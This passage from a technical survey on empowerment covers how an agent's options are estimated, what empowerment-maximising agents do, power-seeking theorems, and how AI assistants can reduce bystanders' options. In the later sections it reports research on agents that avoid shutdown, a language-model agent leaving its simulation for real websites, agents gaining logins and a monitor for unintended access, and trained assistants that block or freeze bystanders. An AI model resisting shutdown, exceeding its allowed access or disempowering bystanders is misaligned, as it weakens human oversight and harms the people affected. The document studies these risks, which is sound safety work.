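For example, suppose a boat's engine moves it forward with strength 1 and a thruster moves it sideways with strength 0.5, with a noise variance of 1 in both directions. The floor is 1 for forward motion and 4 for sideways motion. With 5 units of power, the water level is 5, so the engine gets 4 units and the thruster gets 1. The capacity is 1.32 bits, compared with 1.25 for an equal split. With 2 units, the water level is 3, so the engine gets all the power and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

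The amount of computation depends on the size of the matrix, not the number of action sequences, which makes long horizons possible. Shah and colleagues calculate empowerment for a pair of pendulums over 130 time steps. Even if a pendulum had only two possible actions per step, a full channel table would need 2¹³⁰ rows.

The method can be wrong about large actions because the sensitivities describe only small ones. If a door opens with a hard push but not a gentle one, its sensitivity at zero force is zero and the method gives 0 bits, even for a person who can open the door at will. The method overestimates empowerment for a lever that moves freely and then hits a stop, because it counts positions beyond the stop as reachable.

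For several agents, Shah and colleagues repeat the water-filling for each agent in turn, treating the effects of the other agents' actions as extra noise, until the divisions of power stop changing. The work of calculating this noise grows with the square of the number of agents, although distant agents in their simulated flock affect each other so little that the calculation could leave them out. The method assumes that the other agents act at random in the way that would maximise their own information. Measuring a person's options usually requires their empowerment given how others actually behave, which can differ from the method's result.

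When linearisation is too crude, Jung and colleagues use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on a finite list of action sequences and replace the sum over observations with random samples. With N sequences and M samples for each, an update takes about N² × M operations. Five actions over five steps give 3,125 sequences, so with 100 samples for each, an update takes almost a billion operations. Each further step multiplies this by 25.

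When the system's dynamics are unknown, Jung and colleagues learn them from recorded transitions with Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts an average outcome and its uncertainty. To predict several steps ahead, they feed each average prediction into the next and ignore the accumulated uncertainty. They acknowledge that this tends to underestimate the variance but consider the error negligible over the three or five steps they use. Over longer horizons, this could make outcomes look easier to distinguish than they are, inflating the empowerment estimate.

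Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, avoid both the list of actions and the sampling. They use normal distributions to describe the outcomes of each action and of all actions together, which gives an exact formula for the required comparison. They tested the method only on a simulated pendulum, where the value was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still. The approximation can fail badly if the outcomes form separate clusters. Suppose two equally likely actions send an object left or right, each time 10 standard deviations from the centre. The mutual information is 1 bit, but a single normal distribution fitted to all the outcomes gives 3.33 bits because it also covers the empty space between the clusters.

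### Large or unknown systems

When the observations are camera images or web pages, there are too many possibilities to list, and often no model gives their probabilities. One solution is to train a program to guess the agent's actions from what happened afterwards. The better it guesses, the more information the actions must have carried.

To see why, write the mutual information as the uncertainty about the action before and after seeing the observation:

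$$I(A;O \mid s) = H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(a \mid o, s)\big].$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over actions and the observations that follow them, and p(a | o, s) is the true probability of an action given the observation. That probability is usually unknown, so a trained model q(a | o, s) takes its place. The resulting error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(a \mid o, s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid o, s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big] \ge 0,$$

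where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. It follows that

$$I(A;O \mid s) \ge H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid o, s)\big].$$

This is a *variational lower bound*. For the stiff door with equal action probabilities, H(A | s) is 1 bit. A perfect model assigns a push probability 1 when the door is open and one third when it is closed. The bound then equals the true mutual information, 0.311 bits. A worse model that assigns a push probability one half when the door is closed yields 0.25 bits.

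*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) applied this approach to empowerment, building on an earlier algorithm by Barber and Agakov. According to *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method alternates between improving the model's guesses and changing the action probabilities to raise the bound, and it limits the entropy of the actions to stop the calculation from diverging. If the guesses are always perfect and there is no entropy limit, the alternation is the same as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

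Estimates are usually too low, either because the model infers actions poorly or because the search missed useful ones. An agent in a visually complicated room could therefore seem to have fewer options than one in a plain room just because its actions are harder to infer. The bound must also be calculated on data the model was not trained on, because a model can memorise its training examples, and its score on them may then exceed the true mutual information.

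*Contrastive estimation* replaces guessing the action with a matching task. A program sees a situation and an action together with N possible outcomes, of which only one actually followed. It gives each outcome a score f, and training raises the score of the right one compared with the others. The most common version, InfoNCE, uses the bound

$$I \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{e^{f(a,\,o)}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(a,\,o_j)}}\right].$$

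The right outcome is one of the N terms in the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed N and the bound cannot exceed log₂ N. With a batch of 256 outcomes, the limit is 8 bits, so even a perfect scoring program gives an estimate of at most 8 bits when the actions carry 20. Other methods have a related problem. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for any distribution needs exponentially many samples, roughly twice as many for each additional bit.

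Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a batch of 256 but don't report the InfoNCE bound itself. Their estimator, EELMA, trains one score for a future observation given the current observation and action, and another given the current observation alone. It then averages the difference:

$$\hat{E} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_1(o_t, a_t, o_*) - f_2(o_t, o_*)\big],$$

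where o_* is the future observation. The limit of 8 bits applies to the full InfoNCE fraction and not to these raw scores, so it does not directly limit the estimate. The batch size still affects how well the scores are trained.

Training cannot fully determine the raw scores, because adding the same number to every score for a given situation and action multiplies the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by the same factor. That number does, however, affect the difference between f₁ and f₂. Song and colleagues acknowledge that leftover terms can bias the estimate, but write that these vanish at the optimum as the number of comparison outcomes grows. Their formula does not guarantee this for any batch size, so the estimator has to be justified by how well it performs in tests.

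Those tests are fairly encouraging. In simple text games where direct counting is possible, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values. When the researchers described the same states in varied language, direct counting treated each new wording as a new state. Its typical error was 0.30 bits in a grid world and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. An error of 0.13 bits is still large for the puzzle, where the estimated averages were often around 0.3 bits, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the individual values.

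### When a difference is no longer a bound

The difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. This is a problem if we estimate how much information an action adds about the future by taking a lower bound on what the situation and action reveal together, then subtracting a lower bound on what the situation reveals alone. Suppose the true values are 3.0 and 2.5 bits, so the action adds 0.5 bits. Lower bounds of 2.9 and 1.5 bits are both valid, but their difference is 1.4 bits, which is too high. Bounds of 2.0 and 2.4 bits are also valid, and their difference is −0.4 bits.

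The InfoNCE limit makes this worse. A batch of 256 limits both bounds to 8 bits. If the situation alone reveals 12 bits about the future and the action adds 1 bit, the difference between the bounds is zero when both reach the limit, and the action seems to have no effect. One solution is to compare outcomes that all follow from the same starting situation. The InfoNCE bound then applies directly to the information the action adds, and no subtraction is needed. This requires a simulator that can return to the same state, or many records that start there.

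Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, subtract the losses of two programs that predict the next observation, one of which also receives the action as input. They state the assumption this requires, which is that the difference should be accurate at least when both bounds are about equally far from the true values. This condition can easily fail if one prediction task is harder to learn than the other. They call their agent "empowerment-inspired", which is appropriately cautious.

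### Capacity or effective empowerment

Even a perfect estimate may not measure capacity, because many recent papers use "empowerment" to mean the mutual information under the agent's current behaviour, which is effective empowerment. Song and colleagues define their measure this way, although their title and most of their text say "empowerment". They measure the information that one action carries about a randomly chosen later state when the agent follows its usual policy after that action, and they average this over the states the agent visits. Their definition therefore differs from E_k(s) in the length of the action sequence and the timing of the observation, and it also omits the maximisation.

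The stiff door shows how much the maximisation matters. Its capacity is 0.322 bits, whoever pushes it. Effective empowerment is 0.311 bits for someone who pushes half of the time, but only 0.186 bits for someone who pushes a tenth of the time. A change in habits can therefore look like a change in options. This is acceptable for describing what an agent does, as in Song and colleagues' comparisons of language-model agents, but it is a serious problem for finding out whether an assistant has left a person with fewer options.

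When the world is small enough, researchers can report both the maximum empowerment and the agent's effective empowerment. Song and colleagues do this for their text games, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate the maximum. Comparing the two values helps distinguish an agent that has few options from one that makes little use of them. For a large system, a variational method that also optimises the action probabilities comes closer to the maximum than one that only analyses recorded behaviour, but it still gives a lower bound.

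### Checks

The easiest check is to run the method on small cases with known answers. For the corridor with k = 2, it should give 2.32 bits in the centre and 1.58 at either end, and for the stiff door it should give 0.322. Jung's talk includes four more cases. The value must be zero if all actions lead to the same state, or if the outcome is random but has the same probabilities for every action. It must be log₂ m if each of m actions leads to a different state, or if each leads at random to one of several states that no other action can reach. An estimator that counts randomness as control will fail at least one of the random cases.

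Researchers can also run a null test on real data. They shuffle the actions among records that begin in the same situation, so that each outcome is paired with a random action, and then repeat the whole estimation, including any training and maximisation. The result should be close to zero, and any amount above zero is apparent influence that the method produces by chance. For the 100 useless buttons, this test would often give about half a bit and reveal the problem.

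Empowerment cannot be negative or exceed k log₂|A|, so any estimate outside that range is wrong. Song and colleagues report an average of −0.094 bits for invalid attempts to type login details, and attribute it to their approximation. Because the error is at least that large, small positive values from the same estimator also call for caution. Repeating the training shows how much the estimates vary. For one language model on one website, three training runs gave 0.47, 0.43 and 0.37 bits. This spread is wider than the gap between the averages for that model and another on the same site (0.42 and 0.39 bits).

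Finally, a ranking should hold at several reasonable noise levels as well as at several horizons. Adding noise to the observation can never increase the true value, so an estimate that rises substantially when noise is added has a fault. But even a correct calculation can rank two states differently at different noise levels. Suppose an agent controls one direction with strength 10 in the first state and two directions with strength 1 each in the second, with a power limit of 1 in both. At a noise variance of 1, the first state has the higher value, with 3.33 bits against 0.58. At a variance of 0.0001, the second has the higher value, with 12.29 bits against 9.97. If the noise was added only to keep the result finite, neither ranking can be trusted without a reason for choosing that noise level.

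## What agents do when they maximise their own empowerment

Empowerment becomes a rule for behaviour when an agent compares the states it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest value:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[E_k(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a\big].$$

After the move, the agent repeats the calculation from its new state. This rule is *greedy* because the agent only compares states one step away, even though each state's score covers k steps. In the corridor with k = 2, the rule takes an agent from the end wall to the centre. With k = 1, cell 2 and the centre have the same score, so an agent that moves only for a higher score stops in cell 2. Greedy agents can get stuck wherever no neighbouring state scores higher, even if a much better one is a few steps away. Alternatively, a designer can use empowerment as a reward and let a learning algorithm maximise the total over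 time, so that the agent accepts a temporary fall for a later gain.

### Mazes and balancing tasks

Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of each cell in their ten-by-ten maze without running an agent. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, so an agent that maximised empowerment would settle where it could get anywhere quickly. The two measures would differ if the maze contained a predator. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so a dead agent would have zero empowerment, but the average distances would stay the same.

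Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi on a five-by-five grid, where a passenger waits at one of four stops. It ranges from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It is higher near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger is on board, because picking someone up or dropping them off gives the taxi another way to change its situation. A designer would probably choose the same places as subgoals, but empowerment assigns no value to the passenger's arrival itself. The score rises near the destination partly because a delivery resets the world and puts the taxi back in the centre.

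The same researchers ran greedy agents on three simulated balancing tasks. In the first, a motor has to raise a hanging pole but is too weak to lift it directly, so it must swing the pole back and forth. With k = 3 and five motor settings, the agent swung the pole up and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. The pole followed almost the same path as it did under a controller optimised for this goal. The upright position has high empowerment because the pole is unstable there, so small differences in force lead to very different outcomes.

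In the second task, a bicycle counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees, after which no action has any effect and empowerment is zero. The agent kept the bicycle up from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its failures were physically unavoidable. In one case, the agent recovered when the bicycle began to fall to one side but not in the mirror-image case, because the researchers had estimated empowerment from too few random samples. Using more samples fixed this.

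The third system resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can apply force only at the hips. The agent swung up into a handstand and held it, but one of its three actions was a balancing controller that the researchers had designed for the handstand. They also chose the shortest horizon that gave "the desired effect" in each task, and set the noise by trial and error. Empowerment replaced the reward function in these experiments, but the researchers' knowledge of the goal still influenced the result. Jung and colleagues consider the method best suited to tasks in which success means staying in a controllable region, as it does in all three tasks.

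### Worlds that the agent can change

An agent that can move objects can also raise its empowerment by rebuilding its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put a greedy agent in a world of 3 × 3 × 8 blocks, with earth in the lowest five layers. The agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. To score a state, it tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted the different places it reached at the end of them.

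The results depended on the agent's body. After 1,000 turns, an agent that could climb one block at a time had usually dug into the ground and built staircases. A flying agent had removed blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have climbed out of a hole. Its score still included the places it could reach by digging, so staying put preserved the option to dig, even though it would never use it.

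In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. Within 50 turns, the agent typically picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. Nobody had given it the goal of building a bridge, but each step raised its empowerment score. The agent also avoided the lava, even with no penalty for dying, because a dead agent in this model cannot move. If death instead returned the agent to the centre, as the end of an episode does in the taxi world, an empowerment-maximising agent might seek it.

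When the researchers let the lava spread, the agents barely reacted until it blocked many of the sampled sequences. They then survived by building an island, digging tunnels or containing the lava with a dam and a trench. The agents had all started from the same position, and their strategies differed only because the sampling was random.

The block-world agents had an exact model of their world. An agent that has to learn its model has a further problem, because its empowerment is low wherever it cannot predict the results of its actions. *From Curiosity to Competence*, a 2025 paper on exploration and world models, gives the example of slippery ice, where an agent cannot control where it ends up. But an unfamiliar place can look just as unpredictable as ice, and, as Salge and colleagues point out, an agent may then avoid a place it would do better to explore.

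The evidence on whether empowerment encourages exploration is mixed. Massari and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds that gave a reward only for completing the task. Some agents also received the researchers' empowerment-inspired reward, and others a curiosity reward for observations that were hard to compress. The table gives the average number of training frames before an agent first succeeded consistently, over ten runs. A run that never succeeded counts as 10 million frames.

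| Task | No extra reward | Curiosity reward | Empowerment-inspired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Find a key behind one door to open another | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The empowerment-inspired reward helped greatly in the first task, but curiosity worked better. The empowerment-inspired reward made no significant difference in the second task and gave the fastest learning in the third. It depended on the agent's current behaviour, so this was not a direct test of maximising capacity.

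### Evidence from people

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Players tried combinations that were likely to work, but they also favoured objects that would let them make many more. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, which suggests that players used their knowledge of the world to predict what would be useful. "Empowerment" here means the number of further combinations an object makes possible, not a channel capacity.

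In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) used a measure of empowerment closer to the original definition. They observed 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults playing Crafter, a game of gathering materials, making tools and surviving. Participants could play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal or visible score. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300. In both groups, players with higher empowerment made more progress, which the researchers measured by achievements such as making a pickaxe. The relationship was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the researchers do not report its strength in the main text.

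Part of the relationship comes from how the researchers calculated empowerment. For each player, they recorded which actions had led to which results, calculated the one-step capacity of every state and added these up. They treated the results of untried actions as random. A player's total therefore rises when the player discovers an action that works, which is also how players earn achievements. Playing for longer can increase both. The total is closer to a measure of the control a player has learned than to the empowerment of a single state.

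The variety of states visited also correlated with progress in both groups, and the novelty of the actions tried did so in adults, so the data give little reason to single out empowerment as the motive. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), found no such relationship for novelty.

The computer agents in the same study are a more direct reason for caution. One type, trained with a reward for novelty, reached higher empowerment than the children, although its reward did not include empowerment. A high value can therefore be a by-product of a different motive. The researchers did not train any agent to maximise empowerment, because this would have taken too much computation, so it is still unknown whether such an agent would explore as people do.

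Even someone who deliberately prefers options may want them either for their own sake or as a means to another goal. A Little Alchemy player who wants to collect all 720 objects has good reason to make the most versatile ones first, and may not care about options otherwise. An experiment could separate the two motives by announcing that the game is about to end. A player who wants options only as a means should then lose interest in versatile objects.

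### Language-model agents

Song and colleagues applied their estimator, EELMA, to language-model agents that were trying to complete ordinary tasks. They compared EELMA's estimates with the rewards the agents earned to see whether effective empowerment could indicate how capable an agent is without anyone scoring its tasks.

In the text games, agents with higher effective empowerment generally performed better. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, the agents' estimated effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and their performance fell too.

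The results were less consistent in more realistic settings. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen2.5 model. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three sites, but there was no clear relationship on a shopping site where agents also had to reason about prices. Across all the sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39. One reason was that the Qwen model left the simulation for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs on the Reddit copy. This made its outcomes more varied and raised its empowerment estimate, but did not help with the task.

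Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on simulated customer service. For airline tasks, larger models had higher empowerment and higher rewards, although three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six. For retail tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models invented invalid commands, and the resulting variety of error messages raised their empowerment estimates.

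To see which actions scored highly, Song and colleagues hid a username and password on one page of a website and required the agent to log in. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored slightly below zero. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. They suggest using such scores to detect when an agent gains more access than its operators intended.

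Such a monitor could raise false alarms. Like d(a) in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the score of a single action measures how much its outcomes differ from the usual ones, so it can be high for an action that removes options. Suppose an agent permanently logs out one time in ten, and the states that follow can't occur any other way. Logging out then scores log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, while staying logged in scores 0.15 bits. A monitor should therefore also compare the agent's empowerment before and after the action. A high score also wouldn't show that an agent wants power, since these agents logged in because their task required it.

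### Power as a means to other goals

An agent with an ordinary goal may seek power because power is useful for many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this claim. Its theorems apply to worlds with a finite number of states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and each state has a reward. They assume an *optimal* agent, which always takes the actions that maximise its expected reward.

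They define the power of a state as the average reward that an optimal agent could obtain from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here R is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, and V* is the largest total reward an agent can expect from state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

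For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or go to a junction. From the junction it can enter room B or room C, and it can never leave the room it chooses. If the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better room.

The theorems compare two actions, the second of which leaves more options open. The main condition is a symmetry in which the futures after the second action include a copy of all those after the first, with the states relabelled. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Under some further conditions on which states the agent can reach, the second action is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the first. This is what they mean by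 "most" reward functions.

In the example, there are six ways to assign three different rewards to off, B and C. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward should go to the junction in four of them and switch itself off in the other two. Turner and colleagues argue that similar symmetries are common in worlds where an agent can be shut down, because shutdown leaves it with so few possible futures.

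Power in this sense and empowerment often rank states in the same order, but they measure different things. The off state has 0 bits of empowerment because the agent has no choice there, but its power is 1/2 because the state can still have a high reward. If the junction led to 1,000 rooms instead of two, its one-step empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 9.97 bits, while its power would rise only from 0.667 to 0.999. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, but power also requires choosing a discount factor and a distribution of reward functions.

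The main objection to applying the theorems to real systems is that trained agents are rarely optimal and developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them among states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli address the first half of the objection by showing that the tendency can hold for agents that are not optimal, as long as changing an agent's parameters can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. This includes agents that only choose better options more often than worse ones. But the result is about most parameter settings, and developers deliberately select settings that produce the behaviour they want, so it is weak evidence about a setting that people have chosen and tested.

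No such theorem is needed to show that an agent maximising its own empowerment seeks influence, because influence is its goal. An ordinary optimal agent goes to the junction to reach the better room, and gives up its other options when it enters. An empowerment-maximising agent would wait at the junction if it could. It would also avoid being switched off whenever its model predicted the shutdown and another action led to a state with positive empowerment. Its horizon and model limit this tendency, as they did for the block-world agents that ignored distant lava.

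### Groups of empowerment-driven agents

When several agents maximise their own empowerment, one agent's gain can reduce another's empowerment. Shah and colleagues simulated two motor-driven pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could observe and control only its own pendulum. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually reached the upright position and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. The stronger agent's objective included no reward for restraining the other. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could reach the upright position together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated the other.

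The researchers also simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. If the agents don't try to maximise their empowerment, the flock soon moves in a single direction, and each agent loses control of its own heading. When every agent also steers to maximise its empowerment, the flock splits into two streams that move in opposite directions, and average empowerment stays much higher.

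The choice of observation may explain why other models predict different behaviour. Shah and colleagues compare their results with those of Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose agents maximised the number of different views they could have in the future and formed a cohesive flock that moved in one direction. Shah and colleagues' agents observed only their own heading, and each chose its next action as if the others would do nothing. Agents that anticipate one another's responses might behave differently again.

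In another simulation with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved in the opposite direction to the rest of the flock. The others aligned with one another and gave up their freedom of direction.

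## Measuring whose options grow and whose shrink

In the flock with a single leader, reporting only the leader's empowerment would have missed what the other 99 agents gave up. Similarly, an AI assistant in a shared building or computer network may help its *user* but leave a *bystander*, someone it affects without serving, with fewer options. Detecting this requires calculating empowerment separately for each person and deciding what to compare the assistant's behaviour with.

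### The procedure

1. List everyone whose options the assistant could change, including people who never agreed to its presence.
2. Fix one environment model. Each person's actions, horizon and observation must stay the same throughout, and so must the assumptions about how other people behave or respond. Only the assistant's policy may differ.
3. Choose a *reference policy*, the assistant behaviour from which to measure gains and losses.
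4. Calculate each person's empowerment under the reference policy and under the assistant's actual policy.
5. Report each person's change separately.
6. Only then consider a total, and state its scale and weights.

For person i in state s, the change is

$$\Delta E_i = E_k^{(i)}(s \mid \pi) - E_k^{(i)}(s \mid \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where π is the assistant's policy and π_ref is the reference policy. As in the definition that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, each value treats the assistant's policy as a fixed part of the person's environment. A negative change is disempowerment relative to the reference.

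Suppose an assistant can roll a cart from one passage to another, and the reference policy leaves the cart where it is. Nothing is random, and each person observes only their own position after k steps. Moving the cart opens a passage for the user and blocks the bystander's:

| | Cart stays | Cart moves | Change in places | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 2 places (1.00 bit) | 6 places (2.58 bits) | +4 | +1.58 |
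| Bystander | 4 places (2.00 bits) | 1 place (0 bits) | −3 | −2.00 |
| Total | 6 places (3.00 bits) | 7 places (2.58 bits) | +1 | −0.42 |

Moving the cart lowers the total in bits but raises the total number of places, so whether the move counts as an improvement depends on which total is used. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying places. The two people could end up in 2 × 4 = 8 combinations of places before the move and 6 × 1 = 6 after it, a change of log₂(6/8) ≈ −0.42 bits. Adding places treats every place as equally valuable, whoever can reach it. Neither total shows that the bystander no longer has any choice, which is the most important fact in the table.

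On the bit scale, halving someone's options always removes 1 bit. A person who goes from two places to one loses as much as someone who goes from 1,024 to 512, although only the first has lost every alternative. Adding up the bits doesn't protect the bystander either. If moving the cart gave the user nine places instead of six, the user would gain 2.17 bits and the total would rise by 0.17 bits, even though the bystander would still be stuck in one place.

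Bits are even harder to compare between people with different actions. Suppose the bystander also has a keyboard, and the observation includes ten characters of typed text, which adds 60 bits. The cart then reduces the bystander's empowerment from 62 to 60 bits, a fall of only 3 per cent, although the bystander is just as stuck as before. Dividing each value by its upper limit, k log₂|A|, doesn't solve the problem, because splitting each step into two shorter ones doubles k and the limit, even though the person can reach the same places in the same time.

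*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) criticises empowerment as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". This is overstated in one respect when empowerment is calculated as a capacity, because listing the same action twice doesn't change the capacity. But the objection does apply to values divided by k log₂|A| and to estimates that assume all actions are equally likely.

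A total therefore requires a judgement about how much each person's options matter. One could look only at the person with the lowest value, which falls from 1 bit to 0 when the cart moves. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead propose a total that gives more weight to people with little power. Whatever the formula, the report should still include each person's change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly acknowledges that a single score for human agency, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence, leaves open how influence is distributed among people.

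### Choosing the reference policy

Research on side effects offers some guidance, because an AI system meant to avoid unnecessary damage also needs a standard of comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how a badly chosen standard can encourage bad behaviour.

One approach is to compare the present with the state in which the assistant started. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that loses points for any irreversible change from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In a report on people's options, the same comparison would count against the assistant the options people lose when a building locks its doors every evening.

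Another option is to compare the present with what would have happened if the assistant had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, and the comparison will show no difference because the vase breaks either way. Likewise, the comparison would show no effect on people's options if an assistant unlocked a door and later locked it again, even if someone had come to depend on the open door.

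Krakovna and colleagues, like Turner and colleagues, prefer *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, starting from the situation the assistant has already brought about. Unlocking the door then counts as a gain and locking it again as a loss. The comparison has to cover several later steps, because putting a vase on a conveyor belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end.

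For people's empowerment, the reference could also be an earlier version of the assistant, or one that acts at random. Suppose a box traps a bystander in a corner and the assistant never moves the box. The bystander has as many options as they would with an assistant that does nothing, but fewer than with one that moves boxes at random and sometimes frees people by accident. Both results are correct, but to claim that the assistant took options away, we would need to find a loss relative to inaction, and there is none here.

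### Disempower-Grid

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, carried out this kind of comparison in simulation. They add up a bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, with later steps counting slightly less:

$$J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B(s_t; \pi)\right].$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and E_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, without the maximisation. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between the reference and the trained assistant,

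$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi),$$

so a positive value means a loss. Because J_B is a sum over time, it is not a number of bits at one moment. With their 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a steady loss of 0.1 bits per step gives a D_B of about 4.

The theorem concerns actions that, compared with the reference policy, raise the user's future empowerment and lower the bystander's. The bystander loses overall if the number of such actions the assistant takes beyond those the reference policy would take, multiplied by the smallest loss each one causes, exceeds everything the bystander could gain from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, five extra blockages that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits cause a total loss of at least 2 bits. If the bystander can gain at most 1.5 bits elsewhere, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits. The theorem assumes,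 rather than predicts, that the gains are too small to make up for the losses. It does show that the opportunity to block someone is not enough to cause a loss, because the assistant must also use it.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to find out how often this happens. It is a set of 5 × 5 grid worlds containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander follow fixed path-planning rules and receive a new goal whenever they reach one. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, with k = 3, and another to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective included the bystander. The reference policy chose the assistant's actions at random.

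The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

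The paper's abstract gives a range of 27–96 per cent, which combines both objectives. The range for the empowerment objective alone is 27–56 per cent. The 96 per cent comes from an assistant that uses goal inference and can freeze the bystander. The standard errors are 2 to 5 percentage points, and the difference between the objectives is statistically significant only for the assistants that can move any box.

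Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small. If the table does too, rates near 50 per cent are hard to interpret, because random errors in the estimates would make an assistant with no real effect appear to cause a loss in about half of the layouts. Rates of 27 and 31 per cent would mean that the bystander usually did at least as well as with a random assistant. The size of each loss would be more informative than the percentage of layouts with one.

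### How the bystander loses options

In the layouts with the highest disempowerment, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back moved some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this when it maximised the user's empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal. An assistant that could also pull boxes used them to narrow a passage and then stood in the gap, though not in every training run.

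In one layout for the assistant without a body, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant left the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. It counts as a loss only because they compare the assistant with one that acts at random, not one that does nothing.

An assistant that could freeze people froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. The freeze lasted three steps, which is the whole horizon, so the bystander briefly had no influence over their own position. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. They think an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment lacks this incentive, because its calculation already assumes that the bystander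 moves at random.

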